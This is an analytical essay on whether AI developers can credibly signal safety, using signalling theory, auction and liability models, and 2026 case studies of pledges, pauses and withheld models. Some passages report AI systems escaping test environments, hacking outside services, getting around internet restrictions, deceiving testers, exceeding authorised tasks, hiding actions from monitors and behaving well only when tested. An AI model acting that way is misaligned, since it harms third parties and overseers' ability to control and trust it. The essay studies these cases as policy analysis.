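Suppose a public show of safety, such as a large conference, costs every developer 90, and any developer earns 100 if outsiders believe it is safe. An unsafe developer is then as willing to pay for the show as a safe one. Outsiders learn nothing from the show at any price, because both types would pay 99 and neither would pay 101.

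A signal can separate the types if it costs the unsafe developer more, as schooling costs Spence's less productive workers more. It can also work if it earns the unsafe developer less. In the earlier case where developers paid for a tenth of the harm, release was worth 98 to a safe one and 80 to an unsafe one, so a show that cost everyone 81 would attract only safe developers. (Prices can signal safety in this second way, as the section on liability explains.)

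A costly signal screens out unsafe developers when it would cost them too much to send. The amount that safe developers spend doesn't prove safety by itself. A signal that would cost an unsafe developer 100 and a safe one only 1 separates the two and wastes almost nothing. An outsider who sees an expensive signal should therefore ask what it would cost an unsafe developer to send it.

### Why the same game can end in many ways

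In Spence's example, any y* between 1 and 2 gives an equilibrium, a combination of choices and beliefs in which nobody gains by acting differently and the beliefs fit what people do. The running example also has more than one equilibrium when developers move first. A regulator would choose 40 units of burden, the lowest level that separates the types, but outsiders might instead expect 90 and treat anything less as a sign of danger. Safe developers would then take on 90 units and keep 10. Because nobody tries 50 units, nobody discovers that 50 would have been enough proof. In another equilibrium, outsiders ignore burdens, no developer takes one on, and the regulator refuses everyone.

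Many outcomes are possible because the definition of equilibrium doesn't limit what outsiders believe about an action that nobody takes. In 1987 In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed such a limit, known as the intuitive criterion. When outsiders see an unexpected action, they should rule out any type that would do worse by taking it than it does in equilibrium, even if outsiders responded as favourably as possible. If a remaining type would then gain from the action, the equilibrium fails the criterion.

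Suppose outsiders expect a safe developer to take on 90 units, and a developer takes on 50. An unsafe developer would have spent 125 to earn at most 100, while a safe one would gain if outsiders believed it was safe. Outsiders should therefore conclude that the developer is safe, so the equilibrium at 90 no longer holds. The same argument rules out every separating level above 40. It also rules out the equilibrium in which the regulator refuses everyone, since a safe developer could take on 41 units to show that it is safe.

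The criterion does not always favour separation. If 80% of developers are safe and the regulator approves everyone, each developer already gets the full 100. A costly signal could not earn it more, so pooling survives. In Spence's labour market, pooling fails because employers pay an average wage to workers they cannot tell apart and a higher wage to a worker whose signal sets them apart. Safe developers may therefore signal more to customers who will pay extra for safety than to a regulator that can only approve or refuse.

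The criterion is also hard for outsiders to apply, because they must work out what each type of developer would gain from an unexpected action. A regulator can avoid this problem by announcing what it will accept before developers act.

### The share of the reward that signalling burns

When there are only two types of developer, the safe ones have to outdo just one kind of imitator. Costs build up when there are many degrees of safety, because each developer has to outdo the one just below it, which has to outdo the next. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) calculates how much signaling wastes as a share of what each participant would earn if it could reveal its type for free. The model applies to any hidden quality, which we take here to be safety.

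Let θ, which ranges from 0 upwards, measure how safe a developer is. If outsiders believe that its safety is t, the developer earns s·t^β, where s is the size of the stakes and β is the benefit elasticity. A developer that seems 1% safer earns about β% more. An action a costs the developer D(a)·θ^(−σ), where D(a) is the action's difficulty and σ is the cost-advantage elasticity. A developer that is 1% safer pays about σ% less for the same action.

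In a separating equilibrium, safer developers take more difficult actions. Write K(t) for the difficulty of the action that a developer of safety t takes. A developer of safety θ could copy that action and get

s·t^β − K(t)·θ^(−σ).

It must do best by choosing the action meant for its own type, so the derivative with respect to t has to be zero at t = θ:

s·β·θ^(β−1) = K′(θ)·θ^(−σ).

Multiplying both sides by θ^σ gives K′(θ) = s·β·θ^(β+σ−1). The least safe developer has nobody to outdo and does nothing, so K(0) = 0. Adding up from there gives

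K(θ) = s·β/(β+σ)·θ^(β+σ).

The developer's actual cost is K(θ)·θ^(−σ), or s·β/(β+σ)·θ^β. Its reward is s·θ^β. Dividing the first by the second leaves

share burned = β/(β+σ).

| β | σ | Reward for seeming twice as safe | Cost of a given action when twice as safe | Share burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 times as much | one half | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 times as much | one eighth | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 times as much | one half | 67% |

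To check the first row, let s be 100 and the difficulty of each unit of action be 1. A developer with θ = 1 takes 50 units at a cost of 1 each and keeps 50 of its 100. A developer with θ = 0.5 takes 12.5 units at a cost of 2 each and keeps 25 of its 50. If it copied the safer developer, it would spend 100 to earn 100 and keep nothing.

A regulator will rarely know either elasticity exactly, but rough knowledge still helps. If β is 2 and σ is between 1 and 3, Frankel and Kartik show that signalling wastes between 40% and 67%. This share, like the burden in the permit scheme, does not depend on how common each type is.

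The formula includes only private rewards, so we can't use it to judge whether separation is worth having. Frankel and Kartik examine that question in a labour market where employers invest more in workers they believe to be able. When β and σ are both 2, signalling wastes half of the reward, and separation is better than pooling if the standard deviation of ability is larger than its average. When β is 2 and σ is 8, signalling wastes a fifth of the reward, and separation is better if the standard deviation is larger than half the average. Separation may be worth more for AI, because the developer's reward leaves out much of the harm from an unsafe release.

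### Harder signals and lower stakes

In the two-type example, making signals harder or lowering the stakes doesn't change the share of the reward that safe developers waste. If every unit of burden cost both types twice as much, 20 units would deter unsafe developers, and safe ones would still spend 40 of their 100. If release earned only 50, 20 units at the original cost would be enough, and safe developers would spend 20 of their 50. The share is 40% in every case because it equals the ratio of the two types' costs, 1 to 2.5. Lower stakes reduce the total amount wasted, but they reduce the reward in proportion.

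Frankel and Kartik prove this in general for multiplicative costs, where an action's cost is its difficulty multiplied by a number that depends only on the type. The derivation above didn't need to specify D(a), because developers adjust their actions until the difficulty is just enough to separate them. The stakes appear in both the cost and the reward, so they cancel. Frankel and Kartik apply the result to college admissions, where making tests shorter or harder, as different people want, may not change the wasted share. A test that gave able students a larger advantage would reduce it, because that raises σ. Likewise, doubling the length of required safety reports probably wouldn't reduce the wasted share, but asking questions that only a careful developer can answer at low cost might.

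The result fails when better types' cost advantage varies with the size of the action. In one of Frankel and Kartik's examples, an action a costs a²/(θ + a), so small actions cost better types less, but large ones cost everyone nearly the same. Higher stakes lead everyone to take larger actions, and the share burned rises from 50% towards 100%. In another example, the cost is a²/θ + a³/θ², so better types have a greater advantage in large actions, and higher stakes reduce the share from 50% towards 33%. Safety paperwork may be closer to the first example. A careful developer can answer the early questions from work it has already done, but after that it may hire the same consultants at the same rates as a careless one.

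The model also assumes that participants differ in only one way. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that their conclusion about exams might not hold if some students were better at taking tests. The same problem arises in screening AI developers, because a large compliance department can make a developer better at passing tests without making its AI safer.

### Competing to look safest

Competition makes rewards rise more steeply with safety. Suppose N developers compete for a single contract that goes to whichever looks safest, and their safety levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A developer of safety θ beats any one rival with probability θ and all N − 1 rivals with probability θ^(N−1), so β is N − 1. If σ is 1, the share burned is (N − 1)/N. Two developers burn half of their expected reward, five burn 80% and ten burn 90%. A stronger cost advantage lowers the share, but with σ at 3,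 six developers still burn 62.5%.

Frankel and Kartik show that this pattern holds more widely. Under multiplicative costs, more rivals or fewer prizes increase the waste, and as the number of similar competitors grows, their total spending approaches the full value of the prizes. In a small field, extra prizes can greatly reduce the waste. When three developers compete for one contract, each wastes two thirds of its expected reward, but a second contract cuts this to one third for the safest possible developer.

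For AI policy, this suggests that a pass mark may be less wasteful than a ranking. Developers compete in a tournament when a government gives one large contract to whichever looks safest. If a regulator instead licenses everyone who meets a fixed standard, one developer's licence doesn't reduce another's chance of getting one. Customers may still create a tournament if they mostly choose the company with the best reputation.

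Real competition may be less wasteful than the formula implies, for two reasons. First, the participant with the highest inferred quality always wins in the model, but judgments about which AI company is safest are surely noisy. Frankel and Kartik note that some surplus can survive even among many rivals when luck also affects the outcome and costs rise steeply. Second, and more importantly, their calculation leaves out any benefit from the signal itself. If developers compete by fixing faults, some of what the formula counts as waste makes their systems safer, so the tournament result is most worrying for signals that only display safety.

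### An auction for compliance

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators use this kind of competition. The regulator sets a minimum compliance score and bars every model that falls short. It then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the better one in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an all-pay auction because a developer's bid is the money it spends on compliance, which it cannot get back if it loses.

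Under a bare minimum standard, developers spend just enough to pass. In the auction, a developer that values the premium at v spends

p + v·F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz,

where p is the cost of reaching the minimum and F(z) is the probability that a rival values the premium at z or less. Suppose those values are spread evenly between 0 and 40. A developer that values the premium at 40 is sure to win it and spends 20 more than the minimum. One that values it at 20 has an even chance of winning, and spends an extra 5 for an expected gain of 10. Each spends half of its expected premium, the same share as in a tournament between two rivals. Since the regulator always compares developers in pairs, the share does not rise when more of them take part.

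In an earlier version of the paper, Bornstein and colleagues simulated 100,000 developers that bid according to their theory. The auction raised participation by about 15% and average spending by about 20% compared with a minimum requirement alone, though it made little difference when the minimum was very cheap or very expensive to reach. These figures illustrate the mathematics but are not evidence of how real companies would bid.

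The proposal depends on a regulator that can measure compliance. Bornstein and colleagues assume that the regulator can reduce compliance to a single score, using test data drawn from the same distribution as the developer's, and that a higher score always costs more to achieve. They compare this with the rule that an N95 respirator must filter at least 95% of airborne particles, which a laboratory can confirm. No comparable test exists to confirm that a model has no severe hidden fault. In the earlier version, they left the design of the evaluation to future work, suggesting that developers might give the regulator access to the model, with audits and the threat of legal action to deter dishonesty.

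In this auction, only the developers know how much they value deployment and the premium, but the regulator can see how well each model complies. The auction could therefore encourage developers to exceed a standard that the regulator already knows how to measure, but it would not help with an unverifiable claim. If the score captured only part of what makes a system safe, the premium would go to the developers that wanted it most, who may not be the most careful.

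### When AI makes polished evidence cheap

A signal loses value when the types it is meant to exclude can copy it more easily. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, studies how AI tools could have this effect on job applications. Applicants of high or low ability can offer two kinds of evidence. One is a written application, which AI can help produce and which the employer sees only in finished form. The other is a "hard signal" such as a supervised work trial, where AI is less useful. The employer can supervise only a limited amount of this work.

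Vaccari assumes that AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones, so weaker applicants start paying for it at a lower level of application quality. Over some range, a weak applicant with AI can then improve an application with less effort than a strong applicant who still writes her own. The single-crossing condition fails in that range, and a slightly better application doesn't show that the applicant is stronger. A strong applicant might have to improve hers so much to be recognized that it is no longer worth the effort. Both kinds of applicant may then send the same application, leaving the employer unable to tell them apart.

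Lowering the cost of evidence can increase what safe developers spend, even when the signal still separates the types. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a unit of burden in the running example from 2.5 to 0.5 for an unsafe developer and from 1 to 0.4 for a safe one. Deterring the unsafe developer then takes 200 units instead of 40, so safe developers spend 80 instead of 40. They would still spend 40 if AI had cut both costs in the same proportion. If AI had made the two costs equal, no amount of the burden would separate the types.

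Sellers of AI tools may profit from this. In one of Vaccari's examples, a seller improves its tool for both strong and weak applicants. Strong applicants then need applications about 17% larger to stand out, so they buy more assistance. The resources used for signalling rise by about 3%, not counting the seller's development costs. Employers learn nothing more, because they could already tell the applicants apart.

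Hard evidence keeps its value in Vaccari's model. Strong applicants use as much of it as the employer can supervise before they pay for any polishing of their applications, because their cost advantage is greatest with hard evidence. If the employer can supervise enough, hard evidence alone distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones, and nobody buys AI assistance. This result follows from the assumption that AI helps less with hard evidence, but it has some support in practice. Vaccari cites two studies that found that written applications had become less informative, and in one of them employers shifted towards work histories.

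*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) argues that when AI agents advertise their skills to one another, the advertisements can distinguish good agents from bad ones only if keeping up a false claim costs more than it gains. Mittal wants agents to back their claims with evidence that others can reproduce, such as a signed record of a test on a public benchmark. The argument is conceptual, with no new measurements. Mittal concedes that some capabilities are too expensive to test again, and that users must then trust whoever vouches for those capabilities.

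Neither Vaccari nor Mittal studies safety documentation, so what follows is an inference. Outsiders reading a system card or a written safety argument, like those reading a job application, see the finished text but not the work behind it. AI probably saves more effort for a careless developer, which would otherwise have to invent an analysis, than for a careful one that has already done the analysis. If so, length and polish will become less and less reliable as signs of safety. This inference would be weaker if developers used AI mainly to find and fix faults, since the documents would then describe real improvements.

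Evidence is most likely to keep its value when outsiders supervise it or can repeat it, as with tests they design and results they can reproduce with access to the model. A company's record over several years may also help, as work histories do in hiring. But a supervised test is hard evidence only if it is more difficult for unsafe systems to pass than for safe ones. If an unsafe model recognises tests and behaves well during them, passing no longer distinguishes it from a safe model, however closely outsiders watch.

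More supervision may not help either. In another of Vaccari's examples, raising the employer's minimum capacity from nothing to 90% of what full separation would need makes the employer worse informed, because the seller of AI tools responds by serving weak applicants instead of strong ones, and the two groups pool. Developers that build their own language models do not depend on such a seller, so for safety documents this is probably a smaller danger than outsiders being able to supervise only a fraction of the tests they would need to.

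## What have AI developers' own costly signals shown?

AI developers have tried to show that they take safety seriously by promising to pause, keeping finished models off the market and interrupting training. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers a way to classify such acts. It uses four kinds of costly signal from the study of international relations, where one state often has to convince another that it means what it says. The four kinds differ mainly in when the sender bears the cost.

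| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Examples in AI | When an unsafe developer would pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | It is likelier to need to break its word, and somebody would notice and punish it |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens | Testing facilities, registration of algorithms | The work is harder for it |
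| Instalment costs | Bit by bit in the future | Sustained verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres | Its systems keep causing trouble under inspection |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover the cost | Investment in more interpretable models | It would recover less |

The examples are CSET's, but the last column applies the condition from the previous section, that a signal is informative only if it costs an unsafe developer more or earns it less. CSET defines a signal as costly if the sender would lose something by backing down, and an act can meet that definition without helping outsiders tell safe developers from unsafe ones. For each case below, we need to know what the act cost, whether it would have cost an unsafe developer more, and whether anyone punished the developer for going back on it.

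CSET's case from the AI industry compares OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in 2023. In CSET's view, this signal largely failed because the earlier launch of ChatGPT had drawn far more attention and encouraged competitors to hurry. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until a similar product was on the market, which CSET presents as the more convincing signal.

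The comparison caused a dispute because Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that she had criticised the company and praised a rival. Her defenders answered that she had written as a CSET researcher, and that the brief was meant to help policymakers interpret signals, not to tell companies how to behave.

Neither side settled whether an unsafe developer would have lost more from the delay, and there is no obvious reason why it would. A company that delays a release by months loses sales and market position whether or not its model is safe. A system card costs little to write, but an honest one does more damage to a developer with bad results, so in principle candour could separate safe developers from unsafe ones better than delay. But developers choose what goes in the card. Fortune (2025) suggested that Anthropic's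 openness about alarming behaviour in Claude Opus 4 might make other companies less forthcoming. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google had published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model.

### A promise that the developer could withdraw

In theory, tying hands is the cheapest way to separate safe developers from unsafe ones. In the running example, suppose a developer pledges not to release a model without adequate safeguards. A safe developer already has the safeguards, so the pledge costs it nothing. An unsafe one must either give up 100 or break its word. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is at least 100, only safe developers will make it, and nobody wastes anything. If outsiders would catch only half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least 200. But the pledge is cheap talk if a developer can cancel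 it for free before having to act on it, because an unsafe developer can then promise, enjoy the trust and cancel in time.

Anthropic made such a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

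The old pledge probably helped Anthropic while it lasted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. An unsafe developer could have gained in the same way and withdrawn the pledge just as easily. Dropping it doesn't show that Anthropic is unsafe either. A careful company might abandon a promise that its rivals had not matched if it believed that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful ones, and a careless company would give the same explanation.

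It is hard to say whether anyone punished Anthropic for the reversal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by November several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. But much of this anger was about using AI to build more capable AI, not about the dropped pledge. The reversal may have hurt Anthropic's standing among safety researchers, but it did not keep investors away, and the share sale was a great success.

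*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why promises about powerful AI are so hard to make credible. It is about the United States reassuring other countries, but two of the problems it describes also apply to companies. First, an aggressive state can behave well until it has the advantage and then break its word, so the penalty must exceed what it could gain by breaking it at that point. A developer gains more from breaking a promise as its models become more valuable, and the damage to its reputation may not grow as fast. Second, a state's intentions change with its leaders. A company's can too, so even an honest pledge may be weak evidence of what its managers will do in three years.

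Voluntary promises can still work if somebody punishes those who break them. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model a race between two developers in which careless work is cheaper and s times as fast, but brings a risk r of a disaster that wipes out the careless developer's gains. Both would do better if both were careful, yet carelessness spreads anyway, when

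1 − 1/s < r < 1 − 1/(3s).

If careless work is one and a half times as fast, this covers every risk between about 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues then let developers promise each other to be careful. A rival or an institution punishes a developer that breaks its promise by slowing it down, but doesn't punish one that never promised. With these sanctions, voluntary commitments gave socially beneficial results in every version of a short race that they examined. In their model, however, developers can see whether the other side cheated and cannot cancel a promise halfway through. Anthropic was able to cancel its pledge, and if a pledge covers hidden safety work, rivals often couldn't see whether it had been broken.

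Anthropic has at least made changes to its newer promises easier to see. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its public bounty programme. Anthropic set this goal in February, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and recorded it as completed on 6 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans a framework on the pace of AI development by that date. Dates and archives help outsiders notice a broken promise, but they impose no penalty for breaking one, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the jailbreak goal.

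### Withholding a model can mean that it is dangerous

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. UMD DGI's *The Deferral Trap* says the company considered the model too good at cyberattacks to release broadly. Anthropic instead gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before others built similar models.

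Anthropic gave up months of public sales of Mythos but kept some of the model's value by using it internally. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written when the public had already waited four months, reports that this internal use began on 24 February. The post also notes that rivals can use a public model in their own research or train on its outputs. Withholding Mythos therefore protected Anthropic's lead, which any developer would have valued, careful or not.

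An unsafe developer would not have lost more than a safe one by withholding the model. In the running example, both lose 100. If developers had to pay for part of the harm from accidents, release would be worth less to the unsafe one, so it would lose less by withholding. A withheld release is, if anything, evidence that the model is dangerous, which is what Anthropic said about Mythos. It may also be evidence that the developer acts on bad news. This is a different private fact from the one in the running example, and a regulator needs both, because a cautious developer with poor tests can release an unsafe model in good faith.

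Withholding Mythos also left others little to punish later, because withholding a model doesn't amount to a promise to keep withholding it. Without a separate pledge, Anthropic could release Mythos or a successor whenever it thought the time was right.

AI Futures Notes objects to delaying a model's release. It argues that the greatest danger comes from a misaligned model that a company uses internally to build the next one, so a delay does little good if development continues in private. It adds that a delay keeps the public from seeing what AI can do. The post is tentative, and concedes that withholding a model probably reduces misuse in the short term and might be a step towards slower development. It recommends delaying a release only if the company also slows development and internal use. A company that did so would give up more than Anthropic did with Mythos, but outsiders would find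 the slowdown much harder to verify, since regulators often don't know which models a company runs internally.

### OpenAI stops and starts again

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. On 20 September a model in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier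 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI says that its security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives few figures. A two-week stop probably costs a careful company about as much as a careless one. One of the new safeguards is a more interesting signal. OpenAI now monitors what its models do during training that involves tools, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running those models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity.

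Monitoring of this kind could separate developers of safe systems from developers of unsafe ones, because an unsafe system sets off more alerts. Suppose monitoring costs any developer 20, plus 10 in lost time for each serious alert, and that a safe system causes one serious alert and an unsafe system nine. The safe system's developer then pays 30, while the unsafe system's developer pays 110, which is more than the release is worth to it. But the signal works only if outsiders can confirm that the monitoring covers everything and that staff stop work after serious alerts.

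The evidence on both points is mixed. In the September incident the system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the company missed its own standard. In October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

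OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. It did so because the model deceived testers more often than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Astra was not the model in the September incident. Outsiders could not have run the tests, so OpenAI was volunteering bad news. This case is therefore a better candidate for an informative signal than the August pause.

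Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra set OpenAI back less than the word "shelved" suggests. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI kept the underlying base model for later versions, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after the announcement (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). A developer that can repair such a fault quickly loses only a few weeks, while one that cannot must keep its model off the market or go back on its decision. In that respect, an unsafe developer does lose more by shelving a model. But outsiders would still have to know whether GPT-6.2 had stopped deceiving people, had become better at it, or had been released under a lower standard.

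### Why would a company stop?

Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November. Amodei said it had pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. Nolan adds that the company was moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. It will also try waiting 14 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next, although Amodei wants a general waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes the announcement as a pause in general releases. A company that pauses only its releases can go on developing new models and using them internally.

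Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. The delay could still be a credible signal despite this gain, because a successful signal should benefit the sender overall, just as Spence's graduates earn more than they spend on school. The rise would count against the signal only if a careless company could have made the same announcement and gained as much, and nobody can tell that from one company's share price on one morning.

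A pause may also be a forced response to an incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted its August measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's own account names the attack as one of two developments that made the work urgent, along with signs that its upcoming Astra model had dangerous hacking abilities. Almost any company would stop some work after a public disaster, so the pause is much weaker evidence about OpenAI than the disaster is. Amodei says that Anthropic's delay was proactive. Nolan reports rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, though the company had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them.

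Legal pressure may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general was already suing the company and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Releasing a model that had deceived its own testers would have been legally reckless as well as unsafe. The attorney general also said that if Altman meant his public support for a slowdown, he could join a request for a court order against training new models without independent oversight. If legal pressure did explain the decision, it revealed little about OpenAI's character, but it showed that the law can restrain a company even when outsiders don't know its character.

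Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi accepts that the company sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing. At other times, he argues, it does not, or circumstances leave it little choice in ways that are not obvious. He also worries about Amodei's account of how good practices spread. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Recruits who want to fit in might name a practice they never cared about, so what they say may be partly cheap talk.

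### When rivals distrust a true warning

A company that warns of danger may also be trying to slow its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slower industry in 2026, and a rival that is behind could reasonably ask whether they wanted to protect their lead. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, analyses how such suspicion affects a true warning. In the paper's model, two labs each have a private system that gives early evidence of a risk. Each lab decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

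In one result, which the paper calls a hysteresis trap, the labs set their risk threshold for acting too high because they fear losing their place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. In another result, a lab that discloses only evidence that makes a warning look more severe can destroy trust in the labs' disclosures.

An invented example shows how the suspicion works. Suppose a real danger exists 20% of the time, and a lab that finds one always warns its rival. If the lab also gives a false warning half the time when it finds nothing, only one warning in three is true. A rival that pauses only when danger is more likely than not will ignore even the true warnings. If the rival could check enough of the evidence to reduce false warnings to one in ten of the cases where the lab finds nothing, 71% of warnings would be true and the rival would pause.

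The paper likewise concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence. Verification may be difficult in practice because the evidence can include trade secrets. A lab that pauses alone also takes all the losses from stopping, and the danger remains if rivals ignore its warning.

### Checking signals against results

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a rubric based on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average score on the security of model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy a model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

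These scores measure visible compliance. A company with excellent security that says nothing about it would score zero, below a company that describes mediocre security at length. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* also relies on what a company publishes, such as Anthropic's own statement that its web crawler does not enter password-protected pages. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the year after OpenAI had the highest score. Lower-scoring companies may be worse, so the attack doesn't prove that the ranking was wrong. Nobody has an independent measure of safety to test the ranking against.

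The same gap limits what we can learn from every pledge and pause above. To find out whether a signal works, we would have to check whether developers that sent it turned out to be safer than those that did not. The record shows that Anthropic was able to withdraw its pledge, that OpenAI's pauses were short and followed incidents, and that both companies sometimes published bad news about their own models. We cannot tell from this whether either company is safer than one that did none of these things.

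Accidents would eventually provide a measure of safety, but slowly. In the running example, ten releases without a serious accident would raise a developer's chance of being safe from 50% to 88%, provided that it stayed the same type. Real developers change their models and methods with each release, so early results may be weak evidence about later ones.

Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argues for investing in better signals. By benignness he means that a developer or its system poses no significant danger to third parties. In his view, outsiders should have high confidence that the developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident or through weak security, that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate, and that they would notice any change in the developer's intentions early enough to respond. He expects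 companies and countries without such confidence to cut corners for fear that others are doing so, while a careful developer that had it could take its time.

He concedes that this is difficult because AI has so many uses and the evidence can reveal secrets. But rivals have managed something similar. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear weapon sites, and inspectors visit chemical factories without exposing their trade secrets. He proposes working out which information would be enough, tracking the computing power that large projects need, and using neutral auditors who can confirm a claim without publishing all the evidence.

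Brundage's most distinctive proposal is a worldwide system of rewards for people who expose false claims, such as an employee who knows that a lab has shown its auditors the wrong model. This would address one weakness of a public pledge. The reward threatens an unsafe developer more than a safe one because the unsafe developer has more to hide, and the more often insiders report a breach, the smaller the penalty needed to deter it. Brundage warns that the scheme would have to avoid rewarding invented accusations and leaked secrets.

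He wants to try these ideas in pilots with companies before governments depend on them. His model is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. Writing before the 2024 US election, he thought no company's pre-release testing had come close to the standard he had in mind.

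## Can liability, bonds and insurance separate safe from unsafe developers?

Most of the signals AI companies have sent so far would have cost a careless company about as much as a careful one. A penalty for accidents would cost the careless company more on average. In the running example, an unsafe developer is ten times as likely as a safe one to cause a serious accident, so a penalty paid only after an accident costs it ten times as much in expectation. The work required by the permit scheme cost an unsafe developer only two and a half times as much as a safe one.

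A regulator could use this difference by requiring a bond, money that a developer deposits before release and loses if its system causes a serious accident. With a bond of 500, an unsafe developer expects to lose 100, all it would earn, so it does not release its system. A safe developer expects to lose 10 and keep 90.

Society doesn't lose the 10, because a forfeited bond can go to the victims. It gets the full 80 from each safe developer's release, which averages 40 per developer, compared with only 20 under the permit scheme. This is as much as society would get if the regulator could see every developer's type.

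In practice, developers give up returns on the money they post as a bond. Suppose these lost returns equal 5% of the bond. They also deter unsafe developers, so a bond of 400 is enough to keep them out (they would expect to lose 80 in forfeits and 20 in returns). Safe developers then pay 8 in expected forfeits, which is a transfer, and lose 20 in returns, which is waste, but half as much as under the permit scheme.

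If developers could always pay, the regulator could skip the deposit and make them liable for the whole harm of 1,000. Unlike the burden in the permit scheme, full liability would also work for developers of every size without the regulator having to know their earnings, because a developer that must pay for all the harm it causes will release only if its earnings exceed the harm it expects to cause. A small safe developer that earns 30 and expects to cause harm of 6 will release, and a large unsafe one that earns 250 and expects to cause harm of 500 will not. This assumes that developers judge their own risk correctly, and a later section explains why penalties based on harm fail when they don't.

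### When developers cannot pay

Lawyers and economists call a developer judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes, because a court's judgment against it then has little effect. Suppose developers can post a bond of only 300. An unsafe developer expects to forfeit 60 of it and still gain 40 overall, so it releases. To deter it, the regulator has to add 16 units of the costly work from the permit scheme, which cost an unsafe developer 2.5 each. A safe developer then expects to pay 22, with 6 in forfeits and 16 for the work, which costs it 1 per unit.

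| Largest bond that developers can post | Units of burden needed | Cost to a safe developer | Average gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 | 32 | 34 | 24 |
| 300 | 16 | 22 | 32 |
| 500 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

Every additional 100 of bond replaces 8 units of burden. A safe startup with little capital can only post a small bond, so it must bear more of that burden to prove itself than a rich company with an equally safe system.

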